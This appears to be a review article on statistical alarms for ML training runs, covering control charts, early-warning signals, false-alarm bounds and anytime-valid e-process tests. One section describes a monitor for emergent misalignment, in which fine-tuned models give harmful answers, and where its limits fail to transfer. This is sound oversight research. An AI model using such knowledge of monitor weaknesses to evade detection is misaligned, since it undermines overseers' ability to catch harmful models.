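Four studies from 2026 tested alarms on training runs with known outcomes, which let the researchers count the failures each alarm would have caught and the healthy runs it would have interrupted. The models varied in size from tiny image encoders to language models with billions of parameters. Detection ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

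### Charts on signals that kept improving

Kakati trained small image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use. The training was self-supervised, meaning the encoder learned without labels, by giving similar features to two renderings of the same simulated pattern. A simulator produced every image from three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati measured how well a linear model recovered those numbers from the features. This score, called readability, has a maximum of 1.

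In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Across all the declining runs in the study's main comparison, the median peak was 0.97 and the median final value was 0.77. The training loss kept falling throughout. A run counted as declining if it finished at least 0.07 below its peak, and its decline began at the first checkpoint after the peak where a fifth of the drop had occurred. Kakati chose this rule after inspecting 131 runs and applied it unchanged to 16 more.

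The audit covered eleven signals that need no labels: the training loss, two other quantities from training, and eight published measures of feature quality. After the onset of decline, eight of the eleven looked better in the declining runs than in the healthy ones at every checkpoint. The CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley charts were two-sided, so an unusual improvement could also trigger them, but a chart can't easily detect a decline from a signal that also improves in healthy runs.

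Kakati tested alarms on 41 runs, 28 that declined and 13 that did not. Two declines began too close to the end of the data to score, leaving 26. The alarm limits came from four control runs for each of two network designs. The controls were trained on images with a different distribution of shapes, and no run in that setting declined. If the controls had been exchangeable with the monitored runs, a limit at 1.1 times their largest value would have had a false-alarm rate of a little under 20%.

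Kakati standardized the signals in two ways, first against each run's own epochs 30 to 60 and then against the control runs. Epochs 30 to 60 contain only four checkpoints, and the chart could already raise alarms during that window. Kakati designed the second method after seeing the results of the first, and states that neither has a nominal false-alarm guarantee.

An alarm was timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the onset. The table shows the three signals that tied for the best result and one accidental signal that did much better.

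| Signal | Timely alarms, of 26 declines | Alarms in the 13 runs without a decline |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, an estimate of how many dimensions the features occupy | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| α-ReQ, the rate at which variance falls off across feature directions | 9 | 5 |
| SIGReg, a part of the training loss that keeps the features spread out | 9 | 2 |
| LiDAR with wrongly built groups | 23 to 25 | at most 1 |

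Even 9 of 26 overstates how well the alarms worked, because Kakati picked the best results afterwards from more than 150 combinations of measure variants, three charts and two ways of standardizing. Some timely alarms may also be luck. Six of SIGReg's nine came from the network design whose series ended at epoch 150. Those series have 13 scored checkpoints, of which up to three count as timely, so an alarm at a random checkpoint would be timely up to 23% of the time. However, the definition of a timely alarm is strict. The median onset was close to epoch 100, so stopping at an alarm 20 epochs late would still have saved more than half of a 300-epoch run, but such an alarm counted as a miss.

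LiDAR measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread over the feature directions. Each group should contain renderings with the same shape and energy, but Kakati first built groups by mistake in which the shape varied and only the energy was the same. CUSUM and EWMA charts caught nearly every decline on time with these groups, but at most one with correctly built groups, using the same controls and the same 10% margin. The charts and their limits could therefore detect the decline once the signal responded to it. Nobody could build the faulty groups in ordinary training, because that requires knowing which factors generated each image and changing one while holding another fixed.

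The false-alarm counts support only weak conclusions. Even zero alarms in 13 healthy runs would have been consistent, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The high counts are also hard to interpret. If all 13 runs had shared one ceiling set at the largest of four exchangeable controls, six or more of them would have crossed it about 14% of the time. The extra alarms may have come from the mismatch in training data or from an unlucky set of controls.

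It is also unclear how healthy the 13 runs were. In one of the audited settings, declines were uncommon within 300 epochs, but all six runs that Kakati trained to 1,000 epochs declined. Some of the 13 would probably have declined if training had continued, and an alarm in such a run counts as false only because the chosen horizon ended before the decline.

### Failures that leave little trace in the log

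The largest panel comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), who studied whether language models can predict the rest of a training run from its early log in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They collected public logs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found 358 runs whose metrics showed a failure, such as exploding divergence from the reference model, collapsing reward, a jump in loss without recovery, or non-finite values. They drew 100 of these runs and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source.

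Each monitor checked a run up to four times, between 10% and 90% of the run's planned length, using only what the software had logged by then. It could raise one alarm per run. Zhao and colleagues fitted its alarm limit on sources other than the one under test, allowing false alarms in 20% of healthy runs, which is a generous rate.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Compute saved per failing run | Compute lost per healthy run |
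|---|---|---|---|
| Spike in the loss | 17% | 4% | 12% |
| Rule on the gradient norm | 30% | 11% | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 35% | 9% | 8% |
| Boosted decision trees on statistics of the curves | 41% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 7% | 15% |

The last three monitors are language models that read the run's log, description and code. Each compute figure is a share of a run's planned budget, averaged over either all failing runs or all healthy runs.

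Stopping one run in five at random would also catch about 20% of the failures. The loss-spike rule did no better, catching 17% (interval 10% to 25%). The boosted trees did better, catching 41% (interval 32% to 51%), but they also stopped 20.5% of the healthy runs. They stopped 41 failing runs and 41 healthy ones, so half of their alarms were false in a panel where a third of the runs failed. If only 5% of runs failed, about nine alarms in ten would be false.

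In this panel, automatically stopping runs when the trees raised an alarm would have saved compute equivalent to 20 full runs but wasted the equivalent of 34. This approach would break even only if about 46% of runs failed. Pausing a run to inspect it and then resuming it would waste much less, so an alarm this weak might still be useful as a prompt to investigate.

A simple limit on KL divergence from the reference model caught 51% of the failures, more than the trees did. Zhao and colleagues left it out of the comparison because 38 of the 100 failed runs were classed as failures by a KL criterion. KL divergence that ends up above the failure level will often cross a lower alarm limit first, so the alarm was partly predicting later values of the same quantity. If it caught all 38 of those runs, it caught only 13 of the other 62 (21%), about what random stopping would achieve.

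A separate test measured how early failures become visible. The monitors ranked runs by how likely they were to fail, using a stretch of log covering 10% of each run. The rankings were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the stretch ended 2% of the budget before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reached 0.73. When it ended 10% before, Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.61, GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.67 and the boosted trees to 0.65.

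That result is hard to reconcile with the trees' median warning time of 60% of the budget for the failures they caught. Some of those early catches were probably accidental, because a monitor that stops a fifth of healthy runs will also stop some failing runs for reasons unrelated to the later failure.

The limit worked as intended. Zhao and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 20% and got 20.5%, with an interval of 15% to 26%, on sources not used to fit it. So the low detection rate came from the logs, which contained little information about many of the coming failures.

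### A limit set to save compute

In the third study, the signal was much closer to the failure. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on simulated robots. Its critic network estimates Q, the future reward from each action. If the critic is wide and updates several times for each step of experience, its estimates can grow without bound. A guard stopped any run whose critic loss passed 10<sup>8</sup> or average |Q| passed 10<sup>6</sup>.

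Runs on the same robot differed only in their random seed. Within 80,000 steps, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and 11 of 32 on Ant, a four-legged one. Bu and colleagues used the slope of log<sub>10</sub>|Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000 as a warning signal. The guard stopped no run before step 33,000, so the signal was available at least 18,000 steps before any stop. The signal's AUC for predicting which runs the guard would stop was 0.78 on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant. The share of inactive units in the critic, a popular warning sign, did no better than guessing.

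The baseline was the other runs of the same configuration, and the limit was the slope that would have saved the most compute on them. Aborting a doomed run at step 15,000 saves the steps it would otherwise have taken before the guard stopped it, while aborting any other run counts as a loss of all 80,000 steps. This is Shewhart's economic balance, with gains and losses measured in training steps. With limits fitted on some seeds and tested on the rest, the rule aborted 22 of the 31 doomed Walker2d runs and 6 of the other 33, for a net saving of 9.9% of the compute. On Ant, it aborted 10 of the 11 doomed runs and 1 of the other 21.

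Bu and colleagues then fixed the Walker2d limit and ran 21 new seeds twice, once with the rule active and once without. The rule made four false aborts and missed one doomed run, but still saved 130,085 steps, about a quarter of what perfect foresight would have saved. This is the strongest test of a limit in the four studies, because the paired runs show what would have happened to each aborted run. The slope's AUC was 0.88 on the 32 Walker2d seeds used to choose the measurement window, but only 0.72 on the next 32 seeds and 0.75 on the 21 new ones.

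Here too, which alarms count as false depends on how long the runs last. Of the 33 Walker2d runs that the guard did not stop, 30 were still climbing in |Q| near the end, and 18 finished at or above the lowest level at which the guard had stopped another run. Some of the aborts counted as false may therefore have stopped runs that would have diverged later. But climbing runs do not always diverge. Bu and colleagues continued four surviving Ant runs to 200,000 steps, and |Q| fell more than tenfold from its peak in all of them, although it was rising again in three by the end.

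There is little evidence that these runs were degrading, in the sense of losing an ability. Only one of the 64 Walker2d runs ended with the robot's return, the total reward it earns, below half of its best level. The aborted runs had learned about as well as the others. On Ant, where the signal was nearly perfect, no run logged a positive return within 80,000 steps. The study shows that an early signal can predict when the guard will stop a run, but on these robots the stops had little to do with how well the policy performed.

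The guard stopped none of the 40 runs on three other robots (12, 16 and 12 runs). Bu and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 24%, 19% and 24% for the true rates of divergence, and by their method, bounding a rate below 10% takes at least 35 runs without a divergence. (This differs from the 29 given earlier because they used a two-sided approximation instead of a one-sided exact calculation.) On the same 40 runs, they also tried a rule that needs no labelled examples and aborts any run whose slope is above the 75th percentile of the others. The rule had saved compute on Walker2d and Ant, but here it aborted 12 runs and lost 960,000 steps, because some runs are always in the top quarter even when nothing is wrong.

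### Counting checkpoints or counting runs

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, report the best error rates of the four studies. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Measuring it directly means generating and grading many answers at every checkpoint, so the team looked for a signal inside the model that takes less work to measure.

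Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's internal activations under contrasting instructions, such as to be safe or to ignore all safety constraints. They used the difference between the average activations as a direction for harmlessness, and found directions for honesty, helpfulness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence in the same way. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each of the seven directions since fine-tuning began. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then predicted the percentage of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

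The baseline is the model's own starting point, and the forest was trained on 48 calibration runs across four datasets to recognize which movements away from it matter. The monitor raised an alarm when its prediction exceeded 6%, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers misaligned. The test used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three new datasets and three seeds, giving 36 runs with 13 checkpoints each. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%).

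The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 runs, so they are not independent. Nghiem and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole runs, which gave an interval of 0.4% to 4.4% for the false-positive rate. Treating checkpoints as independent would give about 0.6% to 4.6%, so the correction makes little difference to this interval.

It matters much more for how often the alarm would interrupt a harmless run. If false positives were independent, a rate of 2.0% per checkpoint would lead to at least one alarm in 23% of 13-checkpoint runs. But all five false positives occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they might equally count as early warnings. The 12 runs that stayed below 6% raised no alarms, which is encouraging, but so few runs are still consistent with a per-run false-alarm rate of up to 22%.

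Even 12 may overstate the evidence. All the harmless runs used the same dataset of number sequences, which was meant to cause misalignment but did not, and the models changed relatively little during training. Three seeds of the same model on the same data are likely to behave similarly. For a claim about runs on a new dataset, the independent unit is arguably the dataset, and the main test had only three datasets.

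The false-alarm rate also depends on the regression model. When gradient-boosted trees replaced the random forest and everything else stayed the same, the monitor flagged 29 safe checkpoints instead of 5, a false-alarm rate of 11.6%.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the signal responds to harm. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports, had GPT-4o write harmless answers to the same questions, and fine-tuned each model on one version or the other, in 24 runs total. The harmless training moved Llama 72% as far as the dangerous training did, and Qwen 65% as far. Yet the harmless runs ended with at most 0.46% misaligned answers, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% in the dangerous runs. With its limit unchanged, the monitor flagged 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

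In this experiment, a ceiling on total drift high enough to allow the harmless fine-tuning would leave much less room to detect the dangerous kind. Two Llama runs on other datasets had moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%. In the main test, a monitor using only that distance missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The full set of seven movements separated the two kinds of training.

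The monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 dangerous runs, the first alarm came before the model crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main use is to avoid grading answers at every checkpoint.

### Why the signal travels better than the limit

Training loss was a poor signal in all three studies that tested it as a warning. It gave at most 4 timely alarms for the 26 declines in Kakati's audit, and the spike rule did no better than random stopping on the public logs. Nghiem and colleagues found that a loss-based monitor missed 47% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 15.9% of safe ones. The signals that worked measured something close to the particular failure, such as the size of the critic's estimates or movement along a harmlessness direction, so choosing them required knowing what kind of failure to expect.

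A signal can still rank runs correctly after its limit has stopped working. When Nghiem and colleagues had another language model reword the instructions that define the seven directions, the AUC barely changed, from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of dangerous checkpoints missed at the 6% limit rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. They also took monitors calibrated on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and applied them to runs that updated the whole model. The AUC stayed above 0.9, but the monitors missed over a fifth of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating on the new model reduced the share missed to 16.4%.

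The limits were also fragile in the soft actor-critic runs. The limit that worked on Ant aborted 57 of the 64 runs when applied to Walker2d. Lowering the best Walker2d limit by 5% turned a saving of 524,109 steps into a loss of 152,449, even on the seeds used to fit that limit. Recalibrating also takes a lot of compute. Bu and colleagues estimate that the savings would offset their 64 calibration runs only after 584 further runs of the same configuration. The limits fitted on public logs did carry over to new sources, possibly because they were fitted on many sources, but those monitors detected far less.

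The last column of this table gives the highest per-run false-alarm rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence, using the earlier binomial calculation. The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that limits were fixed in advance, so the rate it gives is too low for most of these results, especially SIGReg's, which is one of the best of more than 150.

| Alarm | Healthy runs | Runs with a false alarm | Upper bound on the rate |
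|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg with an EWMA (Kakati) | 13 | 2 | 41% |
| Boosted trees (Zhao and colleagues) | 200 | 41 | 26% |
| Early growth of Q, Walker2d (Bu and colleagues) | 33 | 6 | 33% |
| Early growth of Q, Ant (Bu and colleagues) | 21 | 1 | 21% |
| Seven trait directions (Nghiem and colleagues) | 12 | 0 | 22% |

None of these results rules out a false-alarm rate of 20% per run. Supporting a claim of a 5% rate takes at least 59 healthy runs without an alarm, and only the panel of public logs was that large. The limits used on that panel allowed false alarms in a fifth of healthy runs, and even then the best monitor missed 59% of the failures. With limits strict enough for a 5% rate, it would have missed more.

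## What can be guaranteed when comparable runs are few

A panel of 59 healthy runs is realistic for a small model that a team retrains often. For a large language model, the panel would cost 59 times as much as the run it was meant to protect. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling with Collapse* that opportunities for direct experiments disappear at the largest scales. Teams also change the data, batch size or hardware between large runs, so even the few runs they have completed may not be comparable with the next one.

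Several methods need fewer full-length runs, or none. Each one replaces the missing runs with an assumption, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

### Loss curves from smaller models

Smaller runs are the obvious substitute. If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model one tenth the size takes about one hundredth of the compute, so 59 such runs would together take about 0.6 times the compute of one full run. But the small models' loss curves can't be compared directly with the large model's, because larger models train for longer and reach lower losses.

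Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a rescaling that removes most of the difference. Let L(x) be the loss after a fraction x of training, and L<sub>0</sub> an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data. The normalized curve is

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L<sub>0</sub>) / (L(1) − L<sub>0</sub>)

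In their experiments, transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters had almost identical normalized curves. They call this "collapse", which here does not mean a failing run. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves for different model sizes differed by less than a single model's loss varies between random seeds, in some cases for the whole second half of training.

Part of this precision comes from dividing by the run's own final loss. A run with an unlucky seed tends to have a high loss both late in training and at the end, so the division cancels much of the seed's effect. The division also forces every curve to equal 1 at the end, so no fault can show there, and the final loss isn't known while the run is in progress.

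Bergsma and colleagues extended the result to language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves coincide if models of different sizes have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the same fraction of training over which the optimizer effectively averages its updates. They found that dividing by the final loss without subtracting L<sub>0</sub> worked best. During a run, they choose the divisor that best aligns the stretch from 25% to 50% of training with the smallest model's curve, then chart the remaining difference.

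Comparison with a smaller model's loss curve revealed a fault in the first attempt to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The smoothed training loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, but its difference from the reference curve, taken from a 500-million-parameter model, began to grow at about 60%. That timing pointed to a job restart under a new compute allocation, and the cause was a numerical error that occurred only at certain batch sizes per device. After the repair, the restarted run followed the reference closely.

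But one detected fault can't establish a false-alarm rate, and the family has only five models. With the smallest as the reference, three remain to set a limit for the largest. Even if all four runs were exchangeable, a limit set at the highest value from those three would have a 25% false-alarm rate for the fourth. Exchangeability is also doubtful, because at 234 tokens per parameter the larger models drifted from the common curve late in training while their held-out loss stayed in line with projections. If such harmless differences grow with size, the largest model is the most likely to cross the limit.

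Training 59 small models with different seeds would give a sound limit for a sixtieth small model, but applying that limit to a large model would still be an extrapolation. A team that tries this should align each panel run on its 25–50% stretch, as it will align the new run. Aligning on the final losses instead would make the differences between the panel runs artificially small towards the end. Alignment on the 25–50% stretch hides a fault that raises the new run's loss by 2% throughout that stretch and afterwards, because the divisor cancels the increase completely.

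The meaning of an alarm is also uncertain. Qiu and colleagues could break the match by scaling the learning rate badly, even between small models with nearly identical final losses. A run may therefore depart from the curve because of a poor setting, even if the model has lost nothing it had learned.

### Runs that differ only in hardware

"Comparable" usually means that two runs share their code, data and settings. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) show in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* that this can guarantee little about the outcome. They trained world models, networks that predict the consequences of actions, on human-piloted episodes of a simulated lunar landing. A planner then used each saved checkpoint to land the craft.

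With one random seed, the planner's smoothed average return on an RTX 3080 graphics card peaked at 99.0, but the last ten checkpoints averaged −31.9. The same seed and configuration on an RTX 5090 peaked at 168.0 and finished at 157.6. Smolyanskiy and Shock did not identify the cause. The card type can't be the whole explanation, because another seed did not collapse on the RTX 3080. In a separate set of eight seeds with identical code, five runs collapsed, and validation loss improved throughout.

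Runs with such different outcomes can still be exchangeable, because exchangeability depends on how a team produces its runs. But a single past run predicts the next one poorly, even with the same settings. Collecting 59 non-failing runs would take about 157 attempts if only three in eight succeeded. If the new run might use either card, the panel should include runs on both, in proportion to how likely the new run is to use each.

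In the first version of their study, Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed that one statistic of the world model tracked the planner's return, based on a correlation of −0.71 in a single run. They withdrew the claim after finding correlations from −0.55 to +0.79 in other runs. They had also set an alarm limit for the statistic using 19 runs. On the next 13 runs, the limit caught two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm. They then screened 108 other summaries of the models on 17 runs. The best summary had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome on those runs, but the correlation fell to between −0.17 and −0.09 on 12 new runs.

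### Resampling whole episodes

If a team can't complete more runs, it may be tempted to manufacture them from the data it has. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, use a bootstrap to set limits for a trained agent whose performance may deteriorate after deployment. Successive rewards within an episode can be correlated for hundreds of steps, so drawing single rewards, as Gandy and Kvaløy do with baseline values, would destroy the correlation. Their method draws whole episodes instead:

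1. Record several thousand episodes of the agent under normal conditions.
2. Draw episodes with replacement and join them into an artificial history as long as the planned monitoring period, plus enough earlier episodes for the first test to look back on.
3. Run every planned test along that history, including tests partway through an episode, and record the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least as bad by chance).
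4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Set the limit at the value that 5% of the recorded minimums fall below.
6. During monitoring, raise an alarm when any test gives a p-value below this limit.

Taking the minimum over the whole history accounts for repeated testing, as taking each run's maximum does in the rank method. On a simulated running robot, the total false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5%, even though 40 test points in each of 50 episodes gave 2,000 chances for a false alarm. Results were similar on two other simulated tasks. Greenberg and Mannor used 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes, though they report reasonable results on the running robot with 300.

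The guarantee depends on the agent staying fixed and its episodes being independent. Every reference episode comes from the same trained agent, so resampling captures variation between episodes but not between training runs. Suppose that by some training step, healthy runs' true arithmetic scores have drifted from the baseline by amounts that vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. A test of 1,000 questions adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.45 points. If that noise were the only variation, a limit set three of its standard deviations below the baseline would have a false-alarm probability of 0.13% per check. With the variation between runs included, about 10% of healthy runs would fall below the limit at that step. With 10,000 questions, the limit would be tighter and about a third would fall below it.

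Resampling whole training runs with replacement would include the variation between runs, but four runs provide only four distinct maxima, however many resamples are drawn. The episode bootstrap is best used only to measure the noise in a single evaluation.

### Charts that learn as they monitor

Self-starting charts don't need other runs or a separate baseline period. Factories that make small batches are similarly short of data. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) notes that ARL0 becomes less informative when a production run supplies only a few samples.

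Hawkins described a self-starting CUSUM in 1987. In the usual version for single measurements, each new value x<sub>n</sub> is compared with the mean and standard deviation of all the values before it:

T<sub>n</sub> = √((n − 1)/n) × (x<sub>n</sub> − mean<sub>n−1</sub>) / s<sub>n−1</sub>

If the process is stable and its values are independent and normal, T<sub>n</sub> follows a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The chart converts it to the normal value with the same tail probability. These converted values are independent, so the textbook false-alarm rates apply from the third measurement onwards.

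The conversion makes the chart less likely to signal while data are scarce. A score of 63 after the ten invented arithmetic scores is 3.8 estimated standard deviations below their mean, but its converted value is −2.8, which is inside three-sigma limits.

Detection depends heavily on when the degradation begins. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) calls the healthy period before a shift the "learning time". Suppose a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 monitors a score that drops permanently by one standard deviation. If the drop comes after ten healthy checks, the CUSUM total gains at most about 2.2 on average before the running mean falls enough to cancel the drop, so the chart will often miss it. After 100 healthy checks, the total reaches 5 in roughly 11 checks.

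In training, the greater problem with a self-starting chart is that it relies on the metric being stable, so healthy learning registers as a shift. The chart suits a metric that should stay level, preferably one with a long healthy stretch before trouble is likely.

### Betting against a healthy model

Anytime-valid tests control the probability of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often a team checks the results or when it stops. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys these tests, which are easiest to explain as a series of bets.

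An e-process measures the evidence against the null hypothesis, or null, which is the claim being tested. The process starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time if the null is true. One can think of it as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null at fair or worse odds.

By Ville's inequality, the probability under the null that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Take α = 5%, and suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. Expected wealth under this rule is at most 1, and wealth is never negative, so 20 times the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1, which makes that probability at most 5%.

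For the invented coding model, take the null to be that its arithmetic accuracy is at least 65%. For each test question, drawn at random, the team multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ(0.65 − X)

where X is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.325 and a correct one by 0.825. If accuracy is exactly 65%, the average factor is 0.35 × 1.325 + 0.65 × 0.825 = 1, so the bet is fair. If accuracy is higher, the gambler loses on average. After wrong, wrong, correct and wrong, the wealth is 1.33, 1.76, 1.45 and then 1.92. The alarm comes at 20.

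The size of the bet determines which drops the test can detect. The table shows roughly how many questions the wealth takes to grow from 1 to 20, based on its average logarithmic growth.

| True accuracy | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% or more | Wealth tends to shrink | Wealth tends to shrink |
| 60% | Wealth tends to shrink | 560 questions |
| 50% | 67 questions | 112 questions |

A large bet detects a large drop quickly but loses wealth when the drop is small. A team that wants to detect both can put half its starting wealth on a large bet and half on a small one, because the average of two e-processes is also an e-process.

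The simple version is slow to detect a late drop. At 70% accuracy, the wealth with λ = 0.5 shrinks by about 5% per question. After 1,000 healthy questions it is practically zero, and it would take over 1,000 more at 50% accuracy just to bring it back to 1. The team can fix this by opening a new account at every check. For a run with 75 checks, it can divide its starting unit equally among 75 accounts. The total is still an e-process, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is still at most 5%. An account opened just before the drop starts with 1/75 of a unit and must grow 1,500-fold to reach 20 on its own, but it has no earlier losses to recover.

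### A bound on ever alarming, or a bound on ARL0

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, put a full unit into every new account instead of a fraction of one. If e<sub>t</sub> is the factor by which the bets at check t multiply wealth, the total is

M<sub>t</sub> = e<sub>t</sub> × (M<sub>t−1</sub> + 1)

This generalizes the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. A CUSUM version replaces M<sub>t−1</sub> + 1 with the larger of M<sub>t−1</sub> and 1. Both are e-detectors, meaning that under the null their expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of checks made by then. Raising an alarm when M<sub>t</sub> ≥ c therefore gives an ARL0 of at least c.

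The same limit gives very different guarantees for the two methods. An e-process with a limit of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An e-detector with a limit of 20 guarantees only an average of at least 20 checks before a false alarm, which is little protection in a run of 75 checks. If the run's length is known, the definition of an e-detector also bounds the probability of a false alarm during the run. The e-detector's expected total after at most n checks is no more than n, so with a limit of c, the probability of a false alarm by then is at most n/c. Keeping that probability to 5% over 75 checks requires c = 1,500, the same growth that each of the 75 equal accounts needed.

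*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that controlling the probability of any false alarm often delays detection longer than controlling ARL0 does. The extra delay depends on the logarithm of the required growth. With 200 questions at each of the 75 checks, and accounts split between the two bets in the table, a fall to 60% accuracy would take about eight checks to detect, and a fall to 50% would take one or two.

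Shin and colleagues don't assume that healthy measurements are independent or share a distribution. They tested their method on a basketball team's points margin, with the null hypothesis that its average was −1 or lower. The margin could vary from season to season as long as its average stayed in that range. The method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season. This flexibility is useful in training because the null hypothesis can allow the model to change.

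### Choosing a null that healthy training satisfies

Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm only when the null hypothesis is true. The hypothesis that the score's distribution has not changed is false in nearly every healthy run, so a test of it that works correctly can still raise an alarm in such a run with probability close to 1.

A more useful null is that the score is at most Δ worse than the baseline at every check. In the betting example, the baseline is 70% and Δ is 5 points. One test then has both a ceiling on benign drift, Δ, and a probability of a false alarm over the whole run, α. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor for deployed models should likewise ignore changes that do little harm and maintain its false-alarm rate under continuous checking.

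The guarantee needs no completed runs because it relies only on the randomness in drawing test questions. At each check, the team draws questions at random from a pool after the checkpoint exists. Given everything that has happened so far, the chance of a correct answer is the checkpoint's true accuracy on that pool. The guarantee holds even if accuracy rises, fluctuates or depends on earlier checkpoints.

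Using the same 200 questions at every check would invalidate the guarantee. If those questions happened to be unusually hard for the model, the same bad luck would be counted as new evidence each time, and the wealth could grow until it crossed the limit. Drawing a new sample from a large pool at each check avoids this, even if some questions repeat. The pool must stay out of the training data, or accuracy on it will no longer measure the ability the team cares about.

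The bound covers only runs that stay above the floor. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, whose knowledge score fell by 28 points and then recovered, would have been well outside a tolerance of 5 points. An alarm would have been correct under the null but unwelcome to the team. For non-failing runs in general,

false-alarm rate ≤ α + (share of non-failing runs that ever fall below the floor)

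Estimating the last term also requires a panel of runs. A team without one can justify Δ by the requirements of the model's task and accept that it will be alerted to any loss larger than Δ, even a temporary one.

The choice of null hypothesis also matters. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the null that the average risk since monitoring began never exceeds its nominal level by more than a tolerance. Averaging from the start dilutes late damage. If accuracy falls by 10 points after 60 of 75 checks, the running average has fallen by only 2 points when the run ends, so the null still holds with a tolerance of 5 points.

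### A monitor for stable models

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents an anytime-valid monitor for a deployed model that predicts probabilities. The monitor records where each outcome falls within the model's predicted distribution and ranks that position among all earlier ones. If the positions are independent and come from one distribution, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets that some ranks will come up more often than others and spreads its wealth over all possible starting times.

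Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. With α at 5%, it raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input space. ADWIN, an established drift detector, did better on this benchmark, with 0.9% false alarms, 99.1% detection and delays of 27, 27 and 115. Unlike Farran's monitor, ADWIN has no guarantee over an unlimited monitoring period.

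The monitor needs no baseline period, but a fault present from the first observation looks like normal behaviour. It also responds to improvement as readily as to deterioration. Prediction quality is supposed to change during a training run, so the monitor's null hypothesis would be false from the start.

### Separating a worse model from a changed judge

Many held-out scores come from a language model used as a judge. If the provider updates the judge during a long training run, the scores can fall even though the model being trained has not become worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem for deployed products with two e-processes.

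The first test monitors the product. Its null hypothesis is that the average score for each combination of topic and scoring criterion is no more than 0.05 below its baseline, on a 0-to-1 scale. The second test monitors the judge, which repeatedly scores a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Since those answers never change, only a change in the judge can move its scores relative to the human grades. "No change" is a reasonable null hypothesis here because the judge is supposed to stay the same.

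If the judge's alarm comes before the product's, or within a set window after it, the procedure reports a change in the judge. Li tested this on two datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries, with 60 simulated streams per condition and α set to 10% for each e-process.

- With no change, the method wrongly blamed the judge in 2 of 60 streams on each dataset and never blamed the product.
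- When the judge was switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, it detected the change in all 60 streams of assistant answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries.
- When the product became worse on one topic, it correctly blamed the product in 41 and 56 of 60 streams.

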